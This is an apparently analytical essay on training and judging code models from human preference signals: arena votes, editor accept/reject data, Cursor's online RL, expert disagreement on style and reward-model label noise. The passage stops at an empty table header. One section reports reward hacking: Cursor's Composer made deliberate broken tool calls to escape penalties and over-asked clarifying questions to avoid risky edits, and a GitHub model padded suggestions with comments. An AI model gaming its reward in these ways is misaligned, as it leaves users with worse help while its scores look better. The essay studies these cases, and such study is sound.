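The latest published result on BigCodeReward appears to come from *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, May 2026), which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 60.4% to 66.3%. Its judge writes criteria for the task and compares the two programs on each one. It then repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes, which removes the clearest cases of position bias. A final step weighs the remaining verdicts.

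Most of the improvement came from the human votes. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of them, about 950, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare them with the judge's predictions and write down what people cared about that the judge had missed. Adding these notes to the original judge's prompt, without any training or the other steps, raised its accuracy to 64.4%, which accounted for two-thirds of the total gain. Established methods that score each program separately against a list of criteria lowered the judge's accuracy to between 48.1% and 55.0%.

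Because Li and colleagues tested on the remaining four-fifths of the votes, their scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones. Still, 66.3% is almost exactly what the larger Qwen model scored in the original study, so the best published accuracy has hardly changed. Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges predict people's votes better when they see the application as well as its code. It used a newer dataset of 6,858 votes from Code Arena, a similar site for web applications, and kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. An AI agent performed 30 actions in each application, and the judges received a recording. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with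 the recording. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve measurably with either the screenshot or the recording.

These scores look slightly better than those on BigCodeReward, but Chi and colleagues removed all ties, so a random guess would be right half the time instead of a third. Predicting which of two working web applications a person will prefer is evidently still hard for models, even when they are shown the applications in use. Without a relabelling check like BigCodeArena's, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the judge and how much from disagreement among voters.

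### Training on the votes

Nobody appears to have trained a code model on the BigCodeArena votes. There aren't many of them, and a model trained on them couldn't be fairly tested on BigCodeReward, which consists of the same votes. Li and colleagues used their votes only to write instructions for a judge model whose weights stayed fixed.

The closest experiment used votes from Code Arena. Chi and colleagues trained reward models on 20,160 earlier, unreleased votes. A reward model that saw both recordings and code predicted 70.2% of the newer votes, compared with 68.2% for one that saw only code. They then tuned a code model with a reward model that saw only recordings. Compared with tuning on a code-only reward model, this produced websites with a 6.7-point higher win rate against the original model. The programs were also 35.7% shorter, and their build failure rate was 7.2 points lower.

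The shorter programs are encouraging after NVIDIA's experiment, in which answers more than tripled in length. A reward model that isn't shown the code can't learn to favour long code, but it also can't learn to favour readable code, so this approach suits a small web page better than a program that other people will maintain.

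## Votes and accept-or-reject signals gathered inside the editor

A code editor can collect judgements from programmers while they work, whereas BigCodeArena's volunteers had to visit a website and think of a program to ask for. The editor's completion tool shows the next few lines in grey and records whether the programmer presses Tab to insert them or carries on typing. Each decision carries little information, but thousands of programmers make them all day.

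A research project called Copilot Arena showed users two completions at once, so each choice was a preference label. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, shows one suggestion and trains its model on whether the user accepts it. Cursor gets far more data this way, but an acceptance depends on the user's habits as well as the code.

### Two completions and two keys

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visual Studio Code extension that shows completions from two models, one above the other. Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and each insertion counts as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, an average of seven votes per person. They got free use of the models instead of pay.

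The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, about 390 for every vote. Many suggestions probably arrived after the user had already continued typing. Users who disliked both completions also kept typing instead of voting, so the votes come only from cases in which at least one completion was good enough to insert.

People voted less when they had to wait. Like BigCodeArena, the extension shows nothing until both answers are ready, so the slower model sets the delay. To shorten it, Chi and colleagues estimated from past requests how long each pair of models takes, and drew models i and j together with probability

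$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\theta_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k<\ell} e^{\theta_{k\ell}/\tau}}$$

Adjusting the θ values to minimise the expected wait cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, and every model still got at least 2,000 votes. The constant τ keeps the fast pairs from being chosen too often. With τ at 10, a pair whose θ is 5 higher than another's is chosen only 1.6 times as often.

Chat models also had trouble fitting completions between existing lines, which the task often requires. They repeated code that was already there or got the formatting wrong. Chi and colleagues let the models repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed the overlap automatically. On a benchmark of such completions, this raised the pass rate of Llama 3.1 70B from 7% to 49%. Without this step, many votes would have reflected formatting errors.

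The votes cover 103 programming languages, and only 18% of the tasks resemble the algorithm puzzles that dominate benchmarks. The resulting model ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and at roughly zero with three automatically scored benchmarks. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that human feedback captures qualities that benchmarks miss. That is plausible, but with at most ten models, a correlation of 0.62 would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

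### The pull of the top completion

Users chose the completion shown on top 86% of the time. The extension randomized the order of the models, so this position bias didn't favour any of them, but it added noise that obscured the differences between them.

A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose a share f of the votes go to the top completion without any comparison, and the other voters ignore position. Then

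$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.86$$

which makes f equal to 0.72. Only 28% of the votes, about 3,200, would then reflect a comparison. Even if all of those were right, a vote would pick the better completion just 64% of the time, because the rest are coin flips.

This would explain why the ten models look so similar. According to the published scores, the strongest model beats the weakest in only 55% of votes. If 72% of votes involve no comparison, the strongest model wins about 70% of the rest. If we make the milder assumption that position adds a constant bonus to the top completion's score in the Bradley-Terry model, the figure is 61%. Chi and colleagues recorded every completion's position, so they could have estimated this bonus, but their ranking leaves it out.

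The researchers checked whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median vote took 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 for the bottom one, and they consider 6 seconds too long for a reflex. But 6 seconds is also enough to read one short completion and decide it is good enough. When the two completions were very similar, people who chose the bottom one took longer, as they would if they were looking for the difference. People who chose the top one did not take longer, so many of them had probably never compared the two.

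### Keeping only the votes for the second completion

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion, because someone who pressed Shift+Tab to accept it had almost certainly looked at both.

The filter is effective, but it would discard 86% of the original votes. Under the simple model above, it would discard half of the genuine comparisons, because careful voters also choose the top completion half the time. The remaining votes aren't a fair sample of the careful ones either. A developer who is happy with the first completion has little reason to read on, so the filter favours pairs in which the first one had an obvious fault, and these are presumably easier to judge. Estimating the position bonus instead would have kept all the votes.

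Mittal and colleagues used the filtered votes to test how well 13 model judges predict developers' choices. They took about 500 votes from each of three settings: these completions, coding questions from Chatbot Arena, and edits developers requested to selected code. They gave each pair twice, once in each order, to the judges that compared two answers directly. The table lists the judge with the highest agreement in each setting, counting only the pairs on which that judge's verdict was the same in both orders.

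| Setting | Best judge | Agreement with developers | Pairs with a consistent verdict | Agreement of a human majority (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 82% | 83% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67% | 36% | 70% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56% | 57% | 67% |

The fourth column is the ratio of the two accuracy figures in the paper, assuming that a verdict that changed with the order counts as wrong. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically for judging, changed its verdict with the order or gave no valid answer on almost two-thirds of the chat pairs. Position bias therefore affects model judges as well as developers.

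The human figures come from 30 pairs per setting. For completions, people correctly predicted another developer's choice in 25 of 30 pairs. Their true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 94%, so they may be no better at this than Claude Sonnet 4. All the model judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4o list differences between the paired answers and asked three engineers to explain their preferences, then merged the results into ten features per setting. Another model marked which answer had more of each feature, and a logistic regression estimated how much weight developers and each judge gave each feature.

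For completions, the judges gave too little weight to clarity, such as descriptive variable names, and too much to whether the code's logic matched the expected behaviour. In one pair, a developer chose the function that set its first value explicitly, while five of eight judges preferred one that handled every value in the same loop. In chat, judges overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem. For edits, judges again undervalued clarity, although one, Skywork Critic, gave it more weight than developers did.

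Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on things a judge can't see, such as a team's conventions. The filter could also have contributed, because it removes developers who take the first completion that works, and they may well care less about clarity than those who read both.

There are also statistical reasons for some caution. Of the 390 comparisons (thirteen judges on thirty features), 35 showed a significant gap, but about 20 would be expected to do so by chance. The tests also treat the developers' weights as exact, although they are estimates from about 500 votes. If chance made clarity look too important to the developers, every judge would appear to undervalue it. The finding would be more convincing if a second sample of votes showed the same result.

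### Training on the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, about 4,600 a second. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company trains it on the users' responses. There is no reward model. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

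$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of moving to another place in the code.

Training uses a policy gradient, the family of methods that PPO belongs to. Write s for the state of the user's code, a for what the model does (including nothing), π for the probability it gives to that action and R for the reward. The direction in which to change the model's weights is then the average of

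$$R \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

This makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average is only correct for suggestions from the current version of the model, so each update makes the old data out of date. Cursor then has to release the new version to users and collect fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. GitHub reports similar figures for its next edit suggestions, a feature of its Copilot assistant:

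| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only GitHub's April release led people to accept many more suggestions. The other releases mostly removed unwanted ones. This helps because unwanted suggestions distract people, but it doesn't show that the models write better code.

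A tool's acceptance rate can rise while users get fewer suggestions they want. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, half with a 40% chance of acceptance and half with a 20% chance. Users accept 30 of the 100. If the tool drops the weaker half, they accept 20 of 50. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40%, and Cursor's example reward rises from 5 to 7.5, but users get a third fewer suggestions they want.

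Something like this seems to have happened at JetBrains, which makes code editors. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logs of accepted and ignored completions to predict which ones to hide. In trials with 157 to 278 users per language, acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though those falls could be due to chance. But in a trial with about 3,500 users, a model that decided when to request a completion lowered the share by a statistically significant 2.4%.

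### What an acceptance measures

A vote between two completions largely cancels out a developer's general willingness to accept code, because the same person judges both, but an accept-or-reject signal still reflects it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier ones. Cursor reports that less experienced developers accept Tab's suggestions more readily, while experienced ones accept more from its agent, which carries out whole tasks. Some GitHub users complained that next edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted more of them.

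People who use the tool all day and readily accept its suggestions supply most of the positive training examples, so the model learns most about the kind of code they write.

A rejection is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. In Copilot Arena, half of the votes for the bottom completion took more than 9 seconds. Reading one completion is quicker than comparing two, but a 10-second limit would still count some slow acceptances as rejections.

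Hidden suggestions produce no label. De Moor and colleagues had to switch off their existing filters to collect training data, because the logs would otherwise have contained only suggestions those filters had approved. Similarly, if a model trained like Tab stops making a certain kind of suggestion, it receives no further data on whether users would have wanted it.

The most serious problem is that people accept code that is wrong. Kaufman and Murali's participants missed half of the incorrect assertions even though they had been asked to look for mistakes, and someone in the middle of other work is unlikely to be more careful. De Moor and colleagues cite research in which developers often accepted a suggestion and put off checking it until later. By then the model has already received the reward of 0.75. This kind of training penalizes obvious bugs but gives subtle ones the full reward,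 so it removes the errors that people notice and can reinforce those they miss.

Acceptance rates are usually defended on the grounds that they correlate strongly with how productive developers feel, but this is weak support if those feelings can be far off. The same JetBrains paper cites an evaluation in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive, when it had made them 20% less productive.

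### Waiting to see whether the code survives

Companies have responded by also tracking whether users keep the code they accept. In *The road to better completions* (2025), GitHub writes that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. A new model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub had also changed the model's training data and methods, so it is unclear how much the new measure contributed.

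Cursor has a similar measure for its agent, which Heule and Katz call the Keep Rate in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It is the share of the agent's changes that are still in the code after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to interpret the user's replies. Moving on to the next feature suggests that the agent did its job, while pasting in an error message suggests that it didn't. Heule and Katz use both signals to compare versions of the software around the agent's model.

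Survival is better than acceptance at catching code that a user inserts, tries and deletes ten minutes later. It is less effective at catching bugs that go unnoticed for a year, and it penalises good code that someone removes because plans changed. Neither company reports how survival compares with test results or expert reviews, which would show how much of the problem it solves.

Waiting for a better label also conflicts with training on fresh data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its agent model, Composer, on users' responses. A full round takes about five hours, and feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit. If the reward depended on whether code survived for a month, the model would go through well over a hundred updates before the label arrived. Longer survival is therefore more practical for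 choosing between finished models than for this kind of training.

In a test with users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error. Both improvements are small, but the increase in edits that remained is more informative than a rise in acceptance would be.

### How the models gamed the signal

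Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by making broken tool calls, such as an invalid command to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so the failure never counted against the model. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so Composer couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the model edited less and less until Cursor changed the reward.

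Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is less likely to go unchallenged with real users than in a simulated environment, because people who need to get work done will object. They add that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". That condition failed in both cases. Cursor caught the drop in editing through its own monitoring, and in the meantime users had a worse agent.

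In an early round of reinforcement learning for completions, GitHub's model produced overly long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments. For next edit suggestions, GitHub used a large model as the grader during training and measured acceptance only when testing candidate models with users. Because acceptance wasn't part of training, the model couldn't directly learn to exploit it. Choosing the best of many candidates by acceptance rate still favours whatever pleases users, but much more weakly than training on millions of examples would.

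### Whose code reaches the training data

Privacy settings also affect whose data is collected. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows training on code and editor actions only when a user has turned Privacy Mode off. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual Copilot plans, including the suggestions that users accept or modify, unless they opt out. It excludes business and enterprise plans. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) adds that the company doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, though it may use snippets that Copilot handles while someone works in one.

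GitHub had earlier trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. This is some evidence that such data helps, although acceptance was also the measure of success. Because business customers are excluded, the data will lack much of the code written inside companies other than Microsoft.

Copilot Arena collected users' code for research unless they opted out. Even then, the extension sent their current file to the companies that ran the models, because it couldn't produce completions otherwise. Chi and colleagues released only a small set of examples that they had checked by hand. JetBrains collected the code around the cursor only from its own staff and only for Kotlin. De Moor and colleagues found that models that used this code could filter out more completions while discarding fewer useful ones, but they couldn't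 test these models on customers because the models might have leaked their training data.

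## When experts disagree about style

A programmer who rejects a suggestion may have spotted a bug or may just dislike the style, and an editor's log doesn't record which. To study style on its own, researchers need pairs of programs that both work. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 such pairs in Python for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* and had three experts rate each pair.

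The experts' ratings often differed widely. Averaging the ratings helps if the cause is label noise, but if the experts have different tastes, it produces a model that suits some of them and annoys the rest.

### Forty seconds per pair

The two programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one of four qualities: commenting, modularity (how much the code is divided into functions), computational complexity or readability. For commenting and modularity, Mokhova and colleagues took existing programs, had a language model rewrite them towards the opposite extreme and checked the results by hand. The other pairs came from public collections of human-written solutions.

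The 73 experts, recruited through the research platform Prolific, had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. They also took a screening test in which they judged which program in each of eight pairs had more comments, was more modular or was more complex. Only people who got all eight right could take part, and someone guessing would do that one time in 256. The test shows that the experts could see these differences, but not whether their preferences were stable.

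For each pair, the experts saw both programs and a short statement of how the two differed. They answered on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). Like the scale in NVIDIA's dataset, it had no middle option, because Mokhova and colleagues expected people to use one to avoid choosing. Two indifferent experts could therefore give answers on opposite sides of the scale, one answering 2 and the other 3.

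In a pilot, people rated about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds. At €14 an hour, each label cost about 16 cents. The developers in CodePrefBench took nearly eight minutes per label, although they had to find the differences themselves. In 40 seconds, a rater can notice how many comments a program has but can't think hard about its algorithm.

The choice in the complexity pairs also depends on more than taste. One pair compares bubble sort, which is simpler, with merge sort, which normally scales much better to long lists. Two experts preferred bubble sort and the third slightly preferred merge sort. Bubble sort is a defensible choice for twenty items but a poor one for a million, and the problem description didn't give the length of the list.

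### Is a gap of 1.74 large?

On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points. The gap was largest for commenting, at 1.93, and smallest for readability, at 1.49.

Two people choosing uniformly at random from the six ratings would do about as badly. There are 36 equally likely combinations. Ten of them differ by 1 point, eight by 2, six by 3, four by 4 and two by 5, so the average gap is

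$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 8 \times 2 + 6 \times 3 + 4 \times 4 + 2 \times 5}{36} = \frac{35}{18} \approx 1.94$$

The figure for commenting is almost exactly this. But people don't use a scale uniformly, and the gap expected by chance depends on how they use it. If a share p_i of all ratings are i, two ratings drawn at random differ on average by

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\sum_{j=0}^{5} p_i\,p_j\,|i-j|$$

Suppose the experts mostly gave middling ratings for readability, with 5% of ratings at 0, 20% at 1, 25% at 2, and the upper half of the scale mirroring this. The gap expected by chance would be 1.44, so the observed 1.49 would mean no agreement beyond chance. If they favoured the extremes, with 30% at 0, 15% at 1 and 5% at 2, the gap expected by chance would be 2.33, and 1.49 would mean a fair amount of agreement. Mokhova and colleagues show the distribution of ratings only as a chart, so the published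 numbers aren't enough to tell which case is closer.

They deliberately avoided the usual agreement statistics, arguing that subjective ratings have no gold standard. But checking whether raters agree more often than chance doesn't require one, because it only compares their ratings with each other.

A gap near 1.94 also doesn't mean the experts clicked at random. If half of them always answered 1 and the other half always answered 5, the average gap would be 2.0, even though each expert was perfectly consistent.

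### Why the models look closer to the experts

Mokhova and colleagues also had five language models rate the pairs. At first sight, three agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The table shows two of these models and GPT-5 mini.

| Quality | Between two experts | Qwen3-Coder-30B to experts' average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to experts' average | GPT-5 mini to experts' average |
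|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 2.31 |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| Complexity | 1.67 | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
| Readability | 1.49 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| All pairs | 1.74 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.85 |

The comparison isn't fair, because the first column compares one person with another, while the rest compare a model with the average of three people, which is easier to match. In one commenting pair, the experts' ratings were 5, 1 and 1, so they differed from each other by 2.67 on average. Qwen3-Coder's rating of 2 was only 0.33 from their average of 2.33, but it was 1.67 from their individual ratings on average.

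A model can benefit without looking at the code. If three experts rated uniformly at random, a model that always answered 3 would be 0.89 from their average, while the experts would be 1.94 from each other. Something like this may have happened with readability, where Qwen3-Coder had the smallest gap but its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with the experts'. Claude's correlation was 0.32, despite its larger gap.

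A fair test would leave out one expert at a time and measure how far that expert and the model each are from the average of the other two experts. Until that is done, the correlations are more useful than the gaps. Claude's correlation was 0.45 across all pairs, which would be very unlikely if the experts' ratings were only noise.

The models' own preferences were unstable. The researchers asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between the two matching programs. GPT-5 mini's two choices agreed only 25% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-8B's agreed 90% of the time, but only because it kept choosing the same letter, even after the researchers swapped the programs.

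### Disagreement over review comments

Experts can disagree just as much when style isn't the subject. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review proposed code changes, concentrating on defects because they considered style too subjective. Two software engineers and a technical director at Nutanix, the researchers' company, labelled 60 of the AI comments. They decided whether each comment identified the one bug they knew of in the change, made another valid suggestion or was noise.

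Pairs of these experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, before correcting for chance. If everyone had used the three labels equally often, chance alone would produce 33% agreement, and the corresponding kappas would be about 0.22 and 0.63. With only 60 comments, each agreement figure is also uncertain by 11 to 13 percentage points.

Whether a comment describes a known bug is close to a factual question, so some of this disagreement is probably error. The line between a suggestion and noise can depend on the team. One comment warned that the new code would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, and its published label is "noise". The warning would have been useful to a team that still supported such a version.

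### Error or information

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) write that researchers who regard disagreement as error usually take a majority vote, have the annotators discuss the item until they agree, or drop items that seem too hard. All three methods assume that each item has one true label.

The best support for this view on code comes from Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*. They used two older datasets in which raters, mostly students, had scored the readability of Java snippets. From each they drew 384 pairs of snippets, each pair rated by one person, and looked for anything in the code that could explain the two ratings, whether or not they agreed with the reason. They found no explanation for 32% of the pairs from one dataset and 23% from the other. If people often contradict themselves,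 much of the disagreement between them isn't worth preserving.

A third is a lot, even though these percentages may be somewhat too high. One of the published contradictions is only a difference between "neutral" and "readable", and others might have reasons behind them that two researchers can't see.

The argument for keeping disagreement is that much of it has identifiable causes. In two general chat datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that differences over length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements they examined, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. For code, *From Generic to Personalized* (2026) reports early evidence that developers' preferences for explanations in code reviews vary with their experience and role. The 25 engineers Mokhova and colleagues surveyed also said their style choices depended on the project's requirements.

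Forcing people to agree can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll describe a study that classified television programmes by violence, using rules strict enough to produce high agreement. It put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, a guideline that rewards a comment on every function could produce consistent labels for code that few programmers would endorse.

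Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as error or information depending on the task. It is error when people disagree about how many comments a program has, and information when the disagreement draws on their own experience. This distinction is sensible, but a typical comparison of two programs involves both kinds of disagreement.

A more direct test is to ask the same people twice. Suppose 60% of answers favour many comments and 40% favour few. Two different people will then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If the split reflects firm tastes, people who see a pair again will always repeat their answer, but if everyone is wavering, they will repeat it only 52% of the time. A few dozen repeated pairs would show where a dataset lies between these extremes, as long as people don't remember their earlier answers. Mokhova and colleagues report no repeats, but each expert rated about 89 or 176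 pairs, so it should be possible to check whether the same experts favoured comments throughout.

### One reward for a divided group

Suppose 60% of programmers really do prefer many comments and 40% prefer few. An ordinary reward model has no information about who gave each label, so the Bradley-Terry model fits a single score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This modest difference accurately summarizes the votes.

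Tuning exaggerates the score difference between the two commenting styles. If code with many comments scores 0.41 higher and the KL penalty β is 0.1, the best tuned model multiplies the odds of writing many comments by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that started out writing both styles equally often would then write many comments 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would do so 60% of the time, but a penalty that strict would also limit what the model learns about everything else. Filtering out disagreement, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, would widen the score difference.

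A single model that knows nothing about its user can give users the style they want at most 60% of the time, by always writing many comments. If it chose the style at random to match the 60–40 split, that would fall to 52%.

The majority's choice can still be the wrong default, because a preference label without a strength doesn't record how much people care. Say the 60% would gain 1 point of satisfaction from many comments and the 40% would lose 3. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so code with few comments would be better overall, but the reward model still scores code with many comments higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone when something hidden, such as the annotator's identity, affects the labels. Ratings like Mokhova's contain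 some information about strength, though one person may give a 5 where another who is equally satisfied gives a 4.

They also prove that when several options are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This can reverse a majority. For example, if there is a third style with no comments, and the 60% rank the styles many, few, none while the 40% rank them few, none, many, then few comments scores higher than many, even though the majority prefers many.

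| Style | Share preferring it to "many" | Share preferring it to "few" | Share preferring it to "none" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many comments | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Few comments | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No comments | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now gives its highest scores to programs with few comments, although 60% of people still prefer many comments to few. Programs with few comments may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks them last. But the model scores them highest only because someone added uncommented programs to the dataset.

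### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each output. In their simplest version, each program's score has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that an annotator prefers B to A is

$$P(B \succ A) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

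Suppose a heavily commented program's score has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 across annotators, because some people love it and others hate it. A moderately commented program has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first wins 54% of comparisons, so an ordinary reward model would favour it. But a developer who wants to avoid annoying people can compare the score that each program would exceed with 90% of annotators. This is about −1.6 for the heavily commented program and 0.2 for the moderately commented one, so the second is the safer choice.

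Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chat data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the cautious end of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

Zhang and colleagues developed a variant of the reward model and tested how well it detects pairs of responses that divide annotators. Given one such pair and one on which annotators agreed, it identified the divisive pair about 61% of the time on one of their datasets. An ordinary reward model did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, though the two models predicted preferences equally well. A coding tool could use such a signal to decide when to ask the user.

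Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on code preferences. The methods also don't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or differences of taste, since both widen the predicted range.

### Learning each person's taste

Another option is to give the reward model a separate term for each annotator. For commenting, let x be the share of a program's lines that are comments and w_j a number describing how much annotator j likes them:

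$$P(B \succ A \mid j) = \sigma\big(r_B - r_A + w_j\,(x_B - x_A)\big)$$

Here σ is again the logistic function. The scores r capture what everyone values, such as working code, and w_j is positive for people who like comments and negative for those who don't. Mokhova and colleagues might well have collected enough ratings from each expert to fit this model with a separate w_j for each of the four qualities, but they don't try it.

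Vitale and colleagues tried a different kind of personal model, showing GPT-4o three code snippets with one developer's readability ratings and asking it to predict that developer's other ratings. It did slightly worse than a conventional model trained on everyone else's ratings. This isn't a strong test, because GPT-4o saw only three examples and none of the other developers' ratings, and many of the ratings were contradictory. Such contradictions matter more in a personal model than in a general one, where they largely average out.

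More recently, Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, had language models write guidance for a coding agent from each of 13 developers' past sessions. They then gave the guidance to the agent on other tasks from the same developers. A model judge scored how well the agent completed each task, out of 100:

| Guidance given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
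| None | 65.3 |
| From the developer's own sessions | 67.6 |
| From another developer's sessions | 67.8 |
| From all developers' sessions together | 68.4 |

Guidance from another developer worked as well as the developer's own, so most of the benefit came from advice that suits everyone. Personal guidance beat the pooled version by 5.7 points when the developer had at least six earlier sessions related to the task, but only 12 tasks met that condition. A task-completion score may miss much of a developer's taste, since a program can do everything the developer asked and still have too many comments.

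### Asking instead of inferring

The simplest solution is to let users state their preferences and have the model take them into account. In the 60–40 example, everyone could then get the style they want.

This approach is the most developed of the three for code. The reward models in *Themis* score a program on whichever of five criteria the user selects: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. Describing the criteria in words let one model learn all five with little interference between them. But *Themis* treats readability as a single scale, with no separate settings for people who find frequent comments helpful and people who find them distracting.

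Developers already write such preferences down. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an analysis of 401 open-source projects whose developers use Cursor rules files to tell the assistant the project's conventions. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) turns a user's characteristics into requirements that a program can check, to test whether coding agents follow preferences of this kind.

A written rule covers only the preferences someone thought to write down, and new users may not know what they prefer until they see it. But for a familiar dispute, such as how many comments code should have, writing one line in a rules file takes much less work than estimating the same preference from a hundred noisy labels.

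## What wrong labels do to reward models and fine-tuned models

A rules file can settle how many comments a program should have, but it doesn't help when an annotator prefers a program that doesn't work. In CodePrefBench, the majority votes that chose a side were wrong for about 7% of the correctness pairs and 22% of the efficiency pairs. The harm from these errors depends partly on how common they are, but more on whether they follow a pattern that a model can learn.

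### Random flips

Suppose every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed, whatever the two programs look like. Let p be the share of careful judges who would prefer program B. A recorded label favours B if the judge prefers B and the label is right, or if the judge prefers A and the label is reversed. The recorded preference rate q is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

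If 90% of judges prefer B and a fifth of the labels are reversed, the share of labels favoring B is q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The Bradley-Terry model converts 90% into a score gap of 2.20 but 74% into a gap of 1.05.

The order of the two programs survives. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so B stays ahead as long as e is below one half. At exactly one half the labels contain no information, and above it the reward model learns the reverse of what people want.

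The best tuned model depends on the gap between scores divided by the KL penalty β. Halving the gap therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point. Lowering β can't fully correct for this, because random flips don't shrink all gaps by the same proportion. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the recorded preference for an answer can't exceed 80%, so no gap can exceed log 4, or about 1.39.

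| Judges who prefer B | True gap | Gap after 20% flips | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
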